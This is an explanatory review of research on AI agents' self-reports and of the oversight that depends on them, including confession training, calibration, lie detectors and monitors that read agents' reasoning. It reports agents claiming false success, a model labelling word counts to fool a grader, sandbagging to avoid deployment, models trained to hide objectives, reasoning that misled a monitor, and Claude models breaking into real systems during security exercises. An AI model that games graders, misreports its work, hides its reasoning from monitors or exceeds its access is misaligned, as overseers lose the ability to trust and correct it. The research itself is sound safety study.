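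The stronger judge did better but still made both kinds of error. It could see that a page had become longer, but not how much the extra length would reduce sign-ups. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email field. In that task, the judge never accepted a change that brought no gain. This supports Park and Choi's explanation that the judge's main problem in the first task was missing information. The agent's false claims show a monitoring gap, although it had no way to measure the effect of its changes in advance.

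The simulator's perfect record follows from the design, because the gate used the same measurement that defined a gain. That measurement was also narrow. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted more sign-ups, so the gate accepted the change. The judge rejected a similar change because it would add unverified accounts, and a real business might well reject it for the same reason.

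This was a pilot with one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per gate. The researchers also chose how the simulated users would respond, so the error rates don't estimate how often agents make false claims elsewhere. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes that had exactly no effect as false progress, but the harmful changes that the first two gates accepted all lowered sign-ups. The researchers broadened the definition to include these, which is reasonable but departs from the plan.

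Park and Choi also describe an agent that worked in a loop on a real web service for six weeks. The loop's own review passed all 57 cycles it evaluated, while user numbers and sign-ups stayed flat. The agent eventually recognized the stagnation but continued as before. The review rewarded new analysis, so even an analysis of the stagnation counted as progress, and the agent's failure to change course is therefore not clear evidence of a control gap.

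### Which remedies need good monitoring

The fitted retry rule and the confidence trigger both need confidence that varies with the chance of success. Fitting a rule to past results can't make uninformative confidence useful, and neither can recalibration. Calibration training and the bug-finding prompt try to make confidence more informative. Training a model to decide when to abstain targets control, but its decisions can be only as good as its judgment of its answers. The harness search on blocked tasks improved stopping behavior on familiar tasks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new ones.

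The evidence check and the simulator replace the agent's judgment of whether its work is good enough. They would work even with an agent that always claimed success, as long as someone had specified the right evidence or measurement beforehand. The agent still has to choose what to try next.

Neither check can detect that a task is impossible. On a blocked task, a program that only accepts or rejects completion would keep sending the agent back to work, which would turn a false completion into over-persistence. Liu therefore leaves identifying stuck agents to a separate rule, which must establish whether any way forward remains. Without such a rule, the harness must limit the agent's effort or let the agent ask for help, and asking at the right time again depends on the agent's own monitoring.

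## What the findings mean for oversight that relies on self-reports

A person who supervises hundreds of agents can't read every trajectory, so supervision often depends on what the agents say about their own work. A company might accept work whenever the stated confidence is high enough, or rely on agents to ask for help when they get stuck. It might ask each agent for an honest account after the run, or give an automated monitor the agent's explanation along with its actions. Each scheme depends on different links between the agent's judgment, actions and reports.

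| Scheme | Monitoring | Control | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept work on stated confidence | Needed | | Needed |
| Rely on calls for help | Needed | Needed | |
| Ask for an honest account afterwards | Needed | | Needed |
| Give a monitor the agent's explanation | | | Needed |

A blank means that the scheme can work without that link, though the link may still matter. For example, even a poor call for help brings a person to the problem, but a call is more useful when it describes the problem well. On ImpasseBench, Chen and colleagues found incomplete requests and some improper ones, such as requests to weaken tests.

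A control gap undermines the second scheme, but the third can still work. In the earlier invented example of 100 blocked runs, the agent concluded in 60 that it could not finish but stopped in only 50. If it called for help whenever it stopped, the operator would learn of those 50 at the time. Honest reports afterwards would tell the operator about the other ten, too late to prevent the wasted work but in time to remove the obstacle before the next run. Neither scheme would reveal the 40 runs in which the agent misjudged the task.

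Oversight that relies on a model's calls for help also requires someone to respond to them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the exercise when it could no longer reach its target, and later tried seven more times. The exercise continued, and the model broke into third parties' systems.

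### Accepting work on stated confidence

Suppose agents submit 100 patches, 72 of which fail, and a company accepts every patch that a reviewing model rates at 0.7 or higher. The company accepts about 52 of the failing patches if 72% of them receive such a rating, and about 32 if only 45% do.

These inputs come from Kaddour and colleagues. The overall failure rate is the average for their three models. Ordinary reviews rated 72% of failing patches at least 0.7, and bug-finding reviews rated 45% that high. Two of the figures are 72% by coincidence. The example assumes that the company's tasks resemble the ones in the study, that nobody else checks the work, and that a separate copy of the agent's model gives the rating, as in the study.

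Whether the bug-finding review is better than the ordinary one depends on how many of the 28 working patches it accepts. If both reviews accepted all 28, failing patches would make up 65% of the accepted work after ordinary reviews and 53% after bug-finding reviews. But if the bug-finding review accepted only 17 of the 28, its share would also be 65%. The company would have avoided 20 failing patches but lost 11 working ones, much as if it had accepted less work. This is a real possibility for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by almost the same amount for working and failing patches.

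Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Before the work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested all made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct. When the models reviewed the work for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared judgments were correct.

Using an agent's stated confidence to decide whether to accept its work could also make that confidence less informative. If training rewards the agent when its work is accepted, the agent has an incentive to report high confidence. Rewarding the report separately from the work would remove that incentive.

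### Training models to confess

OpenAI has applied this idea to the accounts a model gives after finishing a task. Ordinary closing messages are a poor source of these, since most of the incomplete file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied ended in a misleading summary. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, when a system message requests one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

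During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it earned by cheating and receives additional reward for admitting it.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that its answer might only approximate them. It then labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if they met the requirement, which could fool a grader that trusted the labels. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. It had already noted the difficulty in its reasoning, so the confession corrected a gap in what it had told the user.

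A model might also try to fool the grader that scores its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task grader, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but an honest admission can point directly to the trick, which makes it easy to verify. If the confession grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick has the higher expected reward.

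OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, so the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

The argument is weaker when the grader can't tell that anything went wrong. An admission may be easy to verify, but a claim that everything went well can be as hard to check as the work itself. If the grader usually accepts such claims, a model could score as well by denying a problem as by admitting it.

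To measure how often confessions miss problems, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating or breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those without misbehavior. The share of misbehavior it left unconfessed therefore depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be one in ten if it misbehaved in 44% of cases but four in ten if it misbehaved in 11%.

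Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions were already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that the behavior had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behavior had occurred.

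The results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had learned from the test materials that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. An operator who read only these confessions would know about the wrong answers but might mistake them for a lack of ability.

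### Mistakes the model has not noticed

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, the cause was almost always ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Confessions therefore help mainly when a model knows about a failure but would not otherwise report it. An agent that wrongly concludes it has read every file can report honestly and still not mention the files it missed.

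Asking a model to confess its mistakes may reveal some that it missed earlier, because the request prompts it to check its work again. For example, a model that counts the words in a letter it wrote may find an error it missed while writing. Better confessions after training could therefore reflect more thorough checking as well as greater honesty. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model without this training the same checklist and amount of computation as the trained model, then comparing their confessions.

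The model's knowledge also limits what direct questions can reveal. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that censored models could identify their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model. In contrast, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in situations described in the abstract. Their direct answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behavior and understated how often they behaved harmfully. An operator is therefore likely to learn more by asking an agent about a particular run than by asking whether it generally tells the truth.

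Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues note that a model's reasoning text has a less rigid structure and may reveal such problems. When they gave automated monitors confessions instead of or in addition to reasoning, the results were mixed, and in many cases monitors with confessions did worse than monitors with reasoning. In some of these tests, the monitors had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal.

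### Learning honesty from simple admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model can learn to admit hidden objectives by practicing on simple factual errors, a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 examples, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

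They then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors using only one airline, even though that airline was far more expensive. They instructed it to keep this objective confidential.

When asked afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained version nearly always admitted it and made false admissions in at most 1% of control cases. Training raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained version revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

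These tests measured reporting but required almost no monitoring, because the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. The model admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it, and its success rates ranged from 45% to 100% across the tasks. An agent could therefore admit to a hidden objective and still be wrong about what it had accomplished.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the method would not help much with unnoticed mistakes. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training the model to say that these answers were false, which was correct but contradicted what it seemed to believe, had little effect on its honesty about hidden objectives. Much of the effect returned when the model instead learned to say that the answers were true, as it seemed to believe. The method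 seems to teach a model to report what it believes, even when that belief is wrong.

The training also made the model less reliable. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that GPT-4.1 trained with the original recipe wrongly answered 43% of a set of factual questions that the untrained model had answered correctly. They tried to avoid this by training on mistakes the model makes naturally. In a direct comparison on such questions, the error rate was 48% after training on supplied mistakes and 11%, close to the untrained model's rate, after training on natural ones.

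But honesty learned from natural mistakes transferred poorly. In one test, the model received a right or wrong answer and an instruction to defend it and conceal any mistake. After training on supplied mistakes, the model confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. After training on natural mistakes, the difference was only 5 points. This is discouraging because operators most want agents to admit their natural mistakes. The evidence comes from one model, most versions of which were trained only once, and the researchers found no clear explanation for the result.

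An operator could avoid the side effects by leaving the working agent unchanged and questioning a specially trained copy about the agent's record. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy detected hidden objectives slightly less often and recovered fewer details. It was also easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could mention instead of the hidden one.

Lie detectors might help operators decide which self-reports to believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 13 models trained to deny a hidden behavior that they acknowledged in their reasoning. Three of the detectors used the models' activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.81 and 0.85 when researchers had only prompted models to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth detector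 read the models' reasoning and reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They add that a model could probably have an undesirable goal without being aware enough of it to report it, in which case even a perfect lie detector would find no lie.

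### When a monitor reads the agent's explanation

A model's explanation can help a monitor understand an action, but it can also lead the monitor to overlook a harmful one. In the most serious incident that Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on real systems while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran an automated monitor on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, but about 1% when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to classify the activity as permitted.

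Removing the reasoning can also cause the monitor to miss harm. In another incident, an internal research model noticed and described harm it had caused. The monitor flagged that run, but when given the messages, calls and results without the reasoning, it flagged none of them. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to see from the actions alone. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm. This would have caught both incidents, but it would roughly double the monitoring and probably produce more false alarms.

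*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of agents' reasoning by rewriting it while leaving their actions and observations unchanged. The rewrites raised automated judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% on web tasks. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes in style did.

Mythos 5's explanation could have come from a gap in monitoring, a gap in reporting, or both. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result without the surrounding conversation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs at only about 1% of its actions. The context seems to have distorted its judgment, which would be a monitoring gap. But in follow-up questioning, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the question was private, compared with 13% otherwise, so it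 may also have left some doubts out of its ordinary answers.

Anthropic also found evidence of a control gap when it returned to the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of responses acknowledging that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about as often. It stopped following the original plan only when told explicitly that a system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

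Anthropic initially reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models said. A monitor makes the same mistake when it treats an agent's stated belief as evidence about the environment.

Explanations may also become less useful as models change. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A monitor that relies on agents to describe their own misconduct could miss more of it when one model replaces another, even if misconduct is no less common.

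### Why self-reports are still useful

Self-reports cost little compared with human review. At the prices in Kaddour and colleagues' study, 100 ordinary reviews cost about $23 and 100 bug-finding reviews about $52. In the acceptance example, the bug-finding reviews would keep out about 20 more failing patches, at an added cost of roughly $1.50 per patch. That may be worthwhile even if the company has to recheck some good patches that the reviews reject. Confession training is also relatively easy to apply to many kinds of task, because OpenAI's method doesn't require people to label which answers broke the rules.

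Overconfident reports can still help people decide what to check first. Suppose 30 of 100 submissions fail and a reviewer has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would find six failures on average. If the 20 submissions with the lowest confidence include 14 failures, checking those would find more than twice as many. The ranking would be just as useful if the agent had rated every submission above 0.9. But 16 failures would remain among the 80 unchecked submissions, so the reviewer should not approve a submission just because the agent's confidence is high.

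Operators can also use a report to decide what to verify. If an agent states that it opened all 221 files, a program can compare the claim with the tool results without reviewing the code. If the agent reports removing a test, someone can look for that change instead of searching the whole patch. These checks work whether the agent was dishonest or mistaken, provided the evidence comes from a source the agent can't alter.

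An operator can act immediately on an agent's admission that it has not fully succeeded, and require outside evidence before accepting a claim of success. On DeployBench, reports of partial success were a useful warning, but the strongest agents claimed success in every failed run that they ended themselves.

An operator could check a random sample of an agent's most confident reports of success to estimate how often such reports are false. If 10 of 50 sampled reports were false, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The operator would need to repeat the checks after changing the model, the harness or the kind of task, because any of these could change how often the reports are true.
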